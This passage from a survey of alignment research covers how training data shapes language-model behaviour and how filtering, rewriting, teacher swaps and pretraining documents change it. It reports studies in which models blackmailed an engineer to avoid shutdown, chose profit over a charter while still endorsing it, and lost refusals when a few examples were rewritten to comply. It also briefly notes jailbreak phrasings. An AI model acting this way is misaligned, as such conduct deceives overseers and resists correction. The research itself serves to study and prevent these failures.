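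A small model may therefore predict well which corpus lowers a larger model's loss but still be a poor guide to which documents produced a particular response. In Anthropic's shutdown example, a developer who relied on the 810-million-parameter model would have removed passages containing "continue existing" and left in the stories about AIs with a survival instinct, which had the most influence on the 52-billion-parameter model.

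## Why can a behavior survive the removal of the data that shows it?

A developer who wants a chatbot to stop repeatedly telling upset users that their feelings are valid can delete the training examples with such replies and train it again. Rosser and Lee tested this approach on seven behaviors of OLMo 3 in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (July 2026). For most of the behaviors, deleting the examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than deleting examples at random.

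### Filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

Repeating all of OLMo 3's SFT for every test would have taken too much compute, so Rosser and Lee ran a small version of it. They started from the midtrained model with 7 billion parameters and trained LoRA matrices on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample with the same mix of subjects as the full dataset.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each model's answers to 100 questions for each of the seven behaviors: using bold type and similar formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, leaning toward the Chinese government's positions, validating the user's feelings, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere.

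Rosser and Lee scored every training example with four kinds of attribution method. EK-FAC estimated each example's influence from gradients. A *probe*, a simple classifier of the model's internal activations, measured how closely an example resembled responses that strongly showed the behavior. A third method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the activations on an example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behavior. Finally, they had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rate each example from −5 to 5. They told it to ignore the topic and look for patterns in the response that might encourage the behavior indirectly.

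For each behavior and method, they removed the top 10% of examples, retrained from the midtrained model, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random. For every behavior except refusal, removing the top 10% hardly reduced the behavior and did no better than random removal. Removing the top 25% did little better.

Validating feelings is the most surprising case. Only about 0.2% of the examples combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and only 1.2% contain the word "feeling", so a 10% cut is large enough to remove all of them. Yet the retrained models told users their feelings were valid as often as before.

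One apparent success was probably a failed training run. Removing the data the probe chose for ethical frameworks reduced that behavior, but the resulting model also scored like the midtrained model on everything else. Rosser and Lee also removed more and more data for both-sides framing, using the language model's ratings to choose it. The behavior declined, but no faster than when they removed data at random.

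By contrast, removing the examples chosen by the probe or the language model reduced refusal, and putting such examples back restored it. A model trained only on coding problems refused no more than the midtrained model. When Rosser and Lee added the 25% of examples that ranked highest for refusal, the resulting model refused more than the one trained on everything except the top 10%.

### A test on known bad data

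The methods might have been bad at finding the right examples. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then removed half of the 12,000 examples.

| Method | Financial examples removed, out of 6,000 | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
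| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge and the probe worked well here, so their failure on OLMo 3's ordinary behaviors needs another explanation. EK-FAC barely beat random removal, so its failure on OLMo 3 is weaker evidence. EK-FAC removed more of the financial examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment. Some financial examples may do much more harm than others, or the results may vary a lot between runs.

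This test is also much easier than the real task. Half of the data came from a single harmful source on one subject, and a language model can recognize bad financial advice by reading it. Nobody knows in advance what an example that encourages both-sides framing looks like, or whether such examples form a distinct group.

Randomly removing half of the financial examples left about three quarters of the misalignment. When only 163 financial examples remained, there was no misalignment. Much of the bad data was therefore redundant, and removing it had a large effect only when little was left.

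### When many causes are each enough

Rosser and Lee also trained the midtrained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Every behavior except refusal appeared in both models, though bold type and validating feelings were less common than after training on the full mix. A developer who deleted all the coding problems would still have the reasoning and science problems, and vice versa.

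Suppose a dataset contains ten batches of dialogues, and any one of them is enough to make a model flatter its users. The model will flatter them unless all ten batches are removed.

| Batches removed | Does the model flatter? | Effect of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | – |
| Any one | Yes | None |
| Any nine | Yes | None |
| All ten | No | The trait disappears |

Removing any one of the ten batches has no effect on the flattery, so the individual effects add up to zero, even though the ten batches together are entirely responsible for it. The finding that removing one batch changes nothing is correct, but it is no evidence that the data as a whole are harmless. The Shapley value would give each batch a tenth of the credit, but that doesn't predict the effect of removing one.

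Retraining on random halves of the data would rarely reveal the cause, since only about one subset in 1,024 would lack all ten batches.

Redundancy also makes the responsible documents harder to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so the model could only have learned each fact from the documents about it. With one document per fact, the attribution method TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 choices were correct. EK-FAC, another attribution method, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search still did well because the functions had distinctive names.

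Part of the trouble lies in how these methods compute their scores. If a model gives the next token a probability of $p$, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},\qquad L_{\text{log-odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Once the model assigns 99% probability to the token that states the fact, the factor $1-p$ shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth, and the rest of the document outweighs it. Yu and colleagues instead used the log-odds gradient and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of their harder tests, gradient similarity then found 100% of the correct documents, up from 1%. With better scores, a developer can therefore find redundant documents, but would still have to remove nearly all of them to remove the fact.

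### Swapping the teacher instead of dropping the prompt

Google DeepMind had found that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT scored close to the production models on safety tests, which made SFT data a natural place to filter. When filtering often failed there too, Google DeepMind developed *post-training diffing*, which replaces responses instead of deleting them. The method needs two training pipelines, one whose model has the trait and one whose model doesn't. The team used Gemini 3 Flash and OLMo 3:

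1. Train Gemini's base model on OLMo's prompts and OLMo's responses. If the trait appears anyway, either pretraining fixed it, or neither pipeline's prompts determine how the model should behave in the test and it falls back on habits from pretraining.
2. Train the same base model on the same prompts, but with responses written by a finished Gemini model. If the trait appears now and didn't before, the responses caused it, since nothing else changed.
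3. Guess which prompts matter. Use Gemini's responses on those prompts and OLMo's on the rest, train again, and then do the reverse.
4. Repeat the third step, but drop the chosen prompts instead of swapping their responses.

The team ran this on 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, with Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the replacement responses. To make sure the results didn't depend on an oddity of OLMo's data, it also used responses from two other models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.

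The study covered three traits. The first was date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year. The second was blackmail in a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity. The third was negative emotion, scored from 0 to 10, after a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong.

Whether date confusion and blackmail persisted depended on which model wrote the training responses. Both persisted when Gemini 3 Flash's base model was trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it was trained on OLMo's responses to the same prompts. Across all three named teachers, students tended to show more of a trait when their teachers did. But students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers, so they weren't simply matching their teachers' rates.

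The team then looked for the prompts responsible for each trait. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts (7% of the data) where either model's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose the 540 prompts (5%) where either response involved role-play. In each case, using Gemini's responses on the chosen prompts and OLMo's on the rest was enough to produce the trait, and swapping the two models' responses removed it. But when the team dropped the chosen prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, the trait was almost unchanged.

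So a small set of examples can control whether a trait appears, even though deleting them has almost no effect. A filtering experiment on the same prompts would have made the examples look irrelevant.

The blackmail result is harder to interpret because OLMo 3 itself almost never noticed the opportunity, so its good score may reflect a lack of capability. This is less of a problem when comparing the Gemini students. The one trained on OLMo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, and was the least likely to blackmail when it did notice. It is also less clear which data carries the trait, because almost every swap the team tried affected blackmail. Adding Gemini's responses to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the mix, increased blackmail. For date confusion, by contrast, no other group of prompts had more effect than its size would predict.

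### A two-weight version of the experiment

Swapping and dropping can give opposite results even in the two-weight model $\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Every prompt has $x_1=1$, and $x_2=1 $ only if the prompt involves a date. The output $\hat y$ is how strongly the response shows the teacher's trait, with Gemini's responses scoring 1 and OLMo's scoring 0. Both weights start at 0.

| Responses to ordinary prompts | Responses to date prompts | Final weights | Trait on a new date prompt |
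|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Gemini | Dropped | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Gemini | OLMo | (1, −1) | 0 |
| OLMo | Gemini | (0, 1) | 1 |
| OLMo | Dropped | (0, 0) | 0 |

If the date prompts are dropped, the training data no longer constrains $w_2$. Gradient descent leaves it at zero, so the model treats date prompts like ordinary prompts and the trait spreads to them. Replacing the dropped examples with OLMo's responses to date prompts pushes $w_2$ to −1, because those responses contradict that generalization. Replacing data removes support for a behavior, as deleting it does, but can also add evidence against the behavior.

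This model assumes that Gemini's ordinary responses contain something related to date confusion, but it doesn't specify what that might be in a real response about, say, cooking or Python.

One of Rosser and Lee's results seems to conflict with this account. They removed the asterisks that mark bold type from the training data and fine-tuned again, but the model used bold in as many answers as before. Removing the asterisks leaves a plain version of each response in the data, which is closer to swapping the responses than to dropping them, so by this account the model should have used bold less.

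The result may not be reliable. A commenter who tried to reproduce it found that removing bold did help, as long as the removal covered the right data and not only the coding examples. The commenter believed the original test had covered only those examples. The commenter also couldn't reproduce the starting point. In the original experiment, fine-tuning raised the share of answers with bold from 29% to 96%, but the commenter's copy of the midtrained model already used bold in 69% of answers. The commenter may have used different questions, and the attempt was quick and relied on Claude, so it is also inconclusive.

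### What could keep the trait alive?

**The filter can miss mild examples of the behavior.** A response can be slightly skeptical about a date without saying so, and a model might generalize from many such responses to open skepticism. This is the most ordinary explanation, and Google DeepMind could not rule it out for date confusion or blackmail. It could also explain why OLMo 3 kept validating feelings, since a dataset can contain plenty of gentle sympathy without the word "valid". It is less plausible for the liberal lean that appeared after training on coding problems alone, because their solutions rarely contain even mild political opinions.

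Google DeepMind considers its results evidence against subliminal learning as the explanation because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. The results with Kimi and GLM as teachers are also evidence against it. However, a shared pretraining corpus also helped subliminal learning in Tang and colleagues' OLMo models, and the two Gemini models could well share much of their pretraining text. The evidence therefore counts more against the usual form of subliminal learning, which depends on shared starting weights, than against every kind of hidden signal.

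**Selection of an assistant persona.** According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If a character who writes tidy, patient solutions to coding problems also tends to present both sides of political questions, training on the coding solutions could produce both habits.

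A small calculation shows why filtering would fail in this case. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to two personas, one that presents both sides and one that doesn't, and every coding solution in the data is 1% more probable from the first. After 1,000 solutions, the odds favoring the first persona have grown by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. Removing 100 solutions still leaves a factor of about 7,700, whichever 100 they are. But replacing just three of the solutions with responses that are 100 times as probable from the second persona would reduce the odds by a factor of about a million, making the second persona more probable.

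Rosser and Lee favor an explanation of this kind for OLMo 3. Its midtraining data included instructions, reasoning, and an earlier dataset from which AI2 built part of the SFT data, so the model had already trained on assistant-style text before SFT began. The midtrained model gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the small SFT run. When Rosser and Lee made it begin its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, its measured behavior moved closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviors the difference disappeared.

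They also cut off responses from the released SFT model just before a behavior appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. Most of the behaviors appeared in the continuations, but validating feelings and refusal appeared much less readily, so SFT seems to have added those two. Of the two, only refusal was easy to filter out, so a persona formed in midtraining can't fully explain why some behaviors survive filtering.

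Rosser and Lee ran a more direct test by starting SFT from the pretrained-only model, before midtraining. That model gave usable answers just 0.6% of the time, and they trained it four times as long. It developed mostly the same behaviors. Filtering worked somewhat better than it had after midtraining, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow subject reproduced less of the full model's behavior. Both changes fit the idea that midtraining had already formed much of the persona, though filtering still did less than the researchers had expected.

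These experiments share a weakness. The small SFT run produced usable answers about half the time, compared with 98% for the released model. Models that showed less of a behavior were also often worse assistants in general, so a fall in both-sides framing could mean that the model had stopped presenting both sides or just that it had stopped answering the question. This might be why random and targeted removal reduced that behavior at the same rate.

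A single "Gemini persona" is unlikely to explain everything, because the three traits responded differently when the team randomly replaced OLMo's responses with Gemini's. Date confusion rose smoothly as more responses were replaced, while blackmail needed fewer Gemini responses. The team considers this mild evidence for something like persona selection, since some quantity appears to build up with more data. But a model switching between two sharply distinct personas should change more suddenly than date confusion did. A gradual blend of characters, or ordinary generalization from mild examples, would fit that curve at least as well.

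If no prompt in the SFT data resembles a user who keeps insisting that the model is wrong, the data don't determine how the model should react, and it may fall back on a habit from pretraining. Filtering can't fix this because there is nothing relevant to remove. This explanation best fits negative emotion, which fell when the team replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with OLMo's and hardly depended on which teacher wrote the responses. But the drop could also have occurred because Gemini's teachers give certain frustrated responses only to Gemini's own prompts, so replacing the prompts removed those responses too. The team could have tested this by keeping Gemini's original prompts and swapping the responses, but didn't run that experiment.

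SFT on OLMo's responses removed date confusion and blackmail from a model with Gemini's pretraining, so pretraining had not made either trait impossible to remove with SFT. Pretraining does seem to affect negative emotion, because Gemini's base model showed considerably more of it than OLMo's after both were trained on the same OLMo data.

### Penalizing tokens instead of deleting documents

In pretraining, too, the effect of influential data depends on what the developer does with it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that contributed most to toxic language. Removing up to 10% of the documents and retraining from scratch reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

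The researchers then changed both the scores and the intervention. High-scoring documents often contained harmless words such as "the", so they subtracted each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text. They selected about 2% of all tokens, mainly from documents with many high scores, along with each token's immediate neighbors. Instead of deleting these tokens, they trained the model to make them less likely. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens in a document, the loss is

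$$L=-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j)+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j)$$

The first sum is the usual pretraining loss on the other tokens. The second raises the loss when the model gives a selected token high probability, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. With $\lambda=0$, the model still reads the selected tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them.

To measure toxicity, Coalson and colleagues had each model complete each prompt 25 times and recorded the highest toxicity score. Across four models, the penalty reduced the average of these scores by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5. The share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4.

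These results alone don't prove that penalizing is better than deleting, because the researchers had also improved the selection. Their results for a 410-million-parameter model separate the two:

| Treatment of the 410-million-parameter model | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic completion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 | 58% |
| Removing documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 0.36 | 33% |
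| Ignoring the selected tokens ($\lambda=0$) | 0.30 | 26% |
| Penalizing the selected tokens ($\lambda=1$) | 0.14 | 9% |

Ignoring the right tokens already halves toxicity, so better selection accounts for a good part of the improvement. Penalizing the same tokens halves it again, probably because the toxic data is redundant. If training ignores some toxic passages, the model can still learn from those the method missed, whereas a penalty also counteracts what it learns from them.

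The penalty raised the perplexity of a Llama model with a billion parameters from 17.8 to 23.0. With $\lambda$ above 1, training became unstable and models repeated the same tokens endlessly. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5% when the researchers instead applied the penalty to a model that had already finished ordinary training. This further training, on up to 800 million tokens, reduced the average highest toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9.

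### Rewriting the same examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest comparison of interventions in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used EK-FAC to choose 2.5% of the SFT examples for each of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then deleted those examples, counted them twice, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. They kept each model's training data in the same order and made the same changes to random examples for comparison.

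The main behavior was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to what the influence scores predicted. Rewriting the responses as abstentions had a much larger effect. OLMo 2 7B originally abstained on 46.9% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting random examples raised this to 50.2%, and rewriting the examples that EK-FAC rated most harmful to abstention raised it to 63.3%. But the EK-FAC rewrite also made the model abstain more often on answerable questions, and the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 68%.

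The team repeated the experiment on safety refusals. The table shows OLMo 2 7B's safety scores (higher is safer) on two sets of harmful requests. The selected examples are those that EK-FAC predicted would strengthen refusal.

| Change to 2.5% of the examples | WildJailbreak, selected | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 79.2 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
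| Delete | 78.4 | 76.3 | 82.5 | 80.6 |
| Double the weight | 77.9 | 79.3 | 81.6 | 85.3 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 88.0 | 79.5 | 85.9 | 84.4 |
| Rewrite to comply | 33.4 | 34.6 | 41.6 | 63.1 |

Deleting the examples that influence scores identified as supporting refusal weakened refusal less than deleting random ones. Rewriting those examples to comply with harmful requests halved the HarmBench score. On WildJailbreak, though, rewriting random examples did nearly as much damage, so changing a few percent of the data can undo refusal there even when the examples are chosen at random.

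Rosser and Lee reduced refusal by deleting data, but they deleted at least four times as large a share of it as Luo and colleagues did. Their most effective methods were the probe and the language model, which Luo and colleagues did not use for their deletions. Both results can be right if refusal depends on a limited group of examples that EK-FAC only partly finds.

Rewriting may be so much stronger than deletion because it produces larger gradients. By the end of training, a model predicts most of its training responses fairly well, so each one contributes only a small gradient and deleting it removes little. A response that the model predicts poorly gives a large gradient. This would also explain why the examples rated harmful to abstention were often good ones to rewrite. Many were questions without a clear answer that the original response had answered anyway, so the rewrite replaced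 an answer with an abstention. Examples that a probe most strongly associated with unanswerable questions were less useful to rewrite, probably because many of their responses already abstained.

Rewriting responses requires knowing what should replace them, which is easy for abstention and refusal but harder for a liberal lean or negative emotion. Rewriting can also overshoot. When it raised the model's WildJailbreak score to 88.0, the score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, fell from 51.6 to 25.2.

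## Where in training should alignment work intervene?

A trait can come from one stage of training and be easiest to change at another. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 4 and other companies' models, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, training for other skills might have generalized badly, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the model reverted to habits from pretraining. They settled on the third. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools, so it taught the model little about how to behave as an agent. The model had probably learned from science fiction what to expect of a threatened AI.

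If they are right, the blackmail came from pretraining. But the fix that needed the least data was fine-tuning on chats in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of these chats cut its rate of misaligned choices from 22% to about 1%, averaged over three tests. Scenarios that closely resembled the tests achieved the same result, but took about 85 million tokens. Replacing the science fiction would have meant pretraining the model again.

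The evidence that the fix works is stronger than the evidence that the misbehavior came from pretraining. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the pretraining explanation. Training a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, but this shows only that such text can change the trait, not that pretraining caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning did not cause the misbehavior, because it fell during that training. But they ran only the parts of reinforcement learning that target harmlessness, so training for other skills could still have contributed.

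### Adding documents to pretraining

A base model learns what to expect of AI systems from text about them, and may behave accordingly when a prompt tells it that it is an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens. For some models, they made about 1% of the text synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. They then asked the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

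| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is an important control because the team wrote no documents for its questions. It had written thousands of documents for each question in the first column, so a model could have done well there by remembering similar situations.

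The effect weakened after SFT and DPO but did not disappear. With a system prompt instructing them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the safety data in these later stages mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would survive later training that targeted those behaviors.

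After post-training, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs was less misaligned than the baseline model, which fits poorly with the idea that models simply imitate what their training data describes. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. They trained only one seed per condition, and a choice between two written options is a weak test of what an agent would do. Scores on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 points on average, and the added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

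The documents may not need to be included from the start. Adding them only in the last 1% of base-model training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a much larger advantage for starting early. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of pretraining documents. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only at the end. At 3 billion parameters, the early model chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than the late one. In smaller models trained on less text, the gap was only about 4 points. Adding the comments late worked at least as well for resisting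 *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Tice and colleagues' documents described AIs facing dilemmas much like those in the test, so a small amount late in training could be enough. Minder and colleagues' comments were about ordinary web pages, and the model had to extend the values to dilemmas it had never seen.

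The early advantage in moral dilemmas also required SFT responses that expressed the same persona as the comments. It largely vanished when the model trained on the original answers to the same prompts, so the values came from an interaction between pretraining and SFT. Further training on chemistry weakened these values in every model, but mixing in some of the earlier safety data restored most of what the models had lost.

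### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Developers can also remove text from pretraining, most often to keep a model from learning how to make weapons. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance* was ten times as resistant to fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. The filter was crude, though. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and developers using it would lose over 8% of their training data.

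Rathi and Radford tried to preserve more useful knowledge by filtering tokens instead of documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They excluded medical tokens from the loss, and in one version also hid them from the model. With hidden tokens, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. They also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, although one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognize it.

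Running the classifier takes a small fraction of pretraining compute. The main weakness is that filtering removes knowledge only from the weights, so an attacker can still paste a textbook into the prompt. Filtering also can't cleanly remove knowledge that harmless work requires.

These results look far better than the attempts to filter dispositions out of SFT data, most of which failed. Knowledge may be easier to filter because a model without the relevant knowledge fails at the task, which is what the developer wants. A model can't lack a disposition in the same way. Even a model that has never read a flattering reply must respond somehow to a user who is wrong, and it may flatter the user anyway.

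The comparison is not entirely fair, because the knowledge filters acted during pretraining and most of the disposition filters acted during fine-tuning. Filtering pretraining text can also change a disposition. When Tice and colleagues tried it, misaligned choices fell by 14 to 18 points, but adding good examples worked much better. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, filtering out documents that a classifier rated harmful brought no improvement comparable to that from the early comments on the moral dilemmas.

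Knowledge can also survive when a filter misses some of the text that teaches it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered out text on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp when only half of the training data had subject labels. On the excluded subjects, the filtered models did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. So redundancy protects knowledge as well as dispositions. Knowledge seems easier to filter mainly because a classifier can recognize nearly all the text that teaches it, while text that encourages a disposition is much harder to recognize.

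### Explaining the intended values

Adding documents during midtraining takes less compute than adding them during pretraining, because a developer can start from an existing base model. The documents usually discuss a *model spec* or *constitution*, a statement of how the developer wants the model to behave and why.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed how this can settle a question that fine-tuning data leave open. They trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both models on the same statements of those preferences. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

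The team also tested the method on agents that could harm someone to avoid replacement. For Qwen2.5-32B, spec documents followed by fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 68% to 5%, while fine-tuning alone, on examples with written reasoning, cut it only to 48%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7% with both steps and to 14% with fine-tuning alone. This gap closed when the team used much more fine-tuning data, so the documents may add little for developers who already do a lot of this fine-tuning.

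Anthropic trained Claude on similar documents. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, documents about Claude's constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Anthropic has used the techniques they describe on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never chose the misaligned action in these tests.

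*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that later data can easily undo this kind of training. The researchers had models choose ships for trading runs. Some models were first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two goals conflicted in the test, GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

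This is less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples fit both goals, and every example that distinguished between them supported the profit goal. Documents can determine which rule a model learns when several rules fit the fine-tuning data equally well, but a few examples can make one rule fit better. Li and colleagues' fine-tuning data never contradicted their documents, so both studies can be right.

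The retrained model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change. The models also did poorly on rules that the documents covered but fine-tuning never trained them to follow. Training on the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with those rules only from 19% to 53%, and the gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone following them.

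### Choosing who writes the responses

Changing the teacher model can remove a trait that survives filtering. Anthropic's experiments show that the reasons given in a response can matter as much as the choice it demonstrates. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined an opportunity to misbehave, but this reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the teacher also discussed its values while declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

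They had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice chats because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehavior they wanted to remove. Finally, they gave the teacher the relevant part of the constitution and had it rewrite each response. Without this step, the trained model's misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

Most of the work is in generating and checking the text. The known failure is that a teacher model can pass on unintended habits, including ones that are hard to see in any single response.

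### Changing the reward

Rewards and penalties apply only to responses that the model gives, so the training prompts have to elicit the behavior that training is meant to change. If every prompt is an ordinary chat with no one to blackmail, a penalty for blackmail never applies.

Kutasov and colleagues think something close to this went wrong with Claude 4. As one remedy, they kept the reward the same but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the harmlessness training, although the tools were of no use for the task. The model's scores on the agent tests then improved somewhat faster.

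A reward also can't separate two motives that lead to the same action. Baines and colleagues repeated their shipping experiment with reinforcement learning instead of SFT, using a version of Gemma 4 that answered without reasoning first. Reading about the charter had raised charter-following by 34 points under SFT but made a difference of only 8 points under reinforcement learning, where the model mostly chose profit. Versions that did reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit.

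The reward can also be wrong. When Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Claude's RLHF to select training transcripts, they got worse results than with a simple check for misbehavior. They also don't expect documents or advice chats to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating. In that case the developer has to fix the reward or, as in inoculation prompting, change the instructions in the prompt.

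### Putting a capability in removable weights

*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes the network and its updates so that a capability develops in a reserved set of weights. The developer can then delete those weights. In Shilov and colleagues' version, training depends on the label of the text:

- On text labeled as biology, the program calculates the gradients as usual but sets them to zero for all the unreserved weights, so only the reserved ones change.
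- On text labeled as something else, it switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On text without a confident label, it trains the whole network normally.

Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject such as biology, they also receive most of the updates from unlabeled text on it, which limits how much of the subject spreads to the rest of the network. In a test with stories in English and Spanish, a model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. With the reserved weights deleted, it retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

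Shilov and colleagues used routing to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. It took only 13 million tokens after a standard unlearning method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Routing slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% to 6%.

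Roland and colleagues added a small removable module for each subject and tested models of up to 5 billion parameters. One training run could supply a model with virology for approved laboratories and one without it for everyone else. For the five combinations of subjects they compared, filtering needed five times as much compute because each combination required its own model. In a test on children's stories, the shared part of the network performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 94% of its training. When half the data had no labels, removing the modules left models only as good on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering.

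When labels were complete, the simpler method of training on general text and then adding a LoRA adapter for each subject did about as well as routing. Routing has the clearest advantage when labels are missing or a user needs several modules at once. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives instruction tuning or RLHF, and they did only one run for each model with 2 billion or more parameters.

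Both studies removed subjects, not dispositions. To route flattery into removable weights, a developer would first have to label the text that teaches it.

### The case for early and the case for late

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that developers rely too much on repairing finished models, which they liken to the film industry's "fix it in post". When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, but the model itself remained biased. Safety fine-tuning can also fail when a user phrases a harmful request in the past tense or writes it in a language with little training data, and even harmless further fine-tuning can weaken it.

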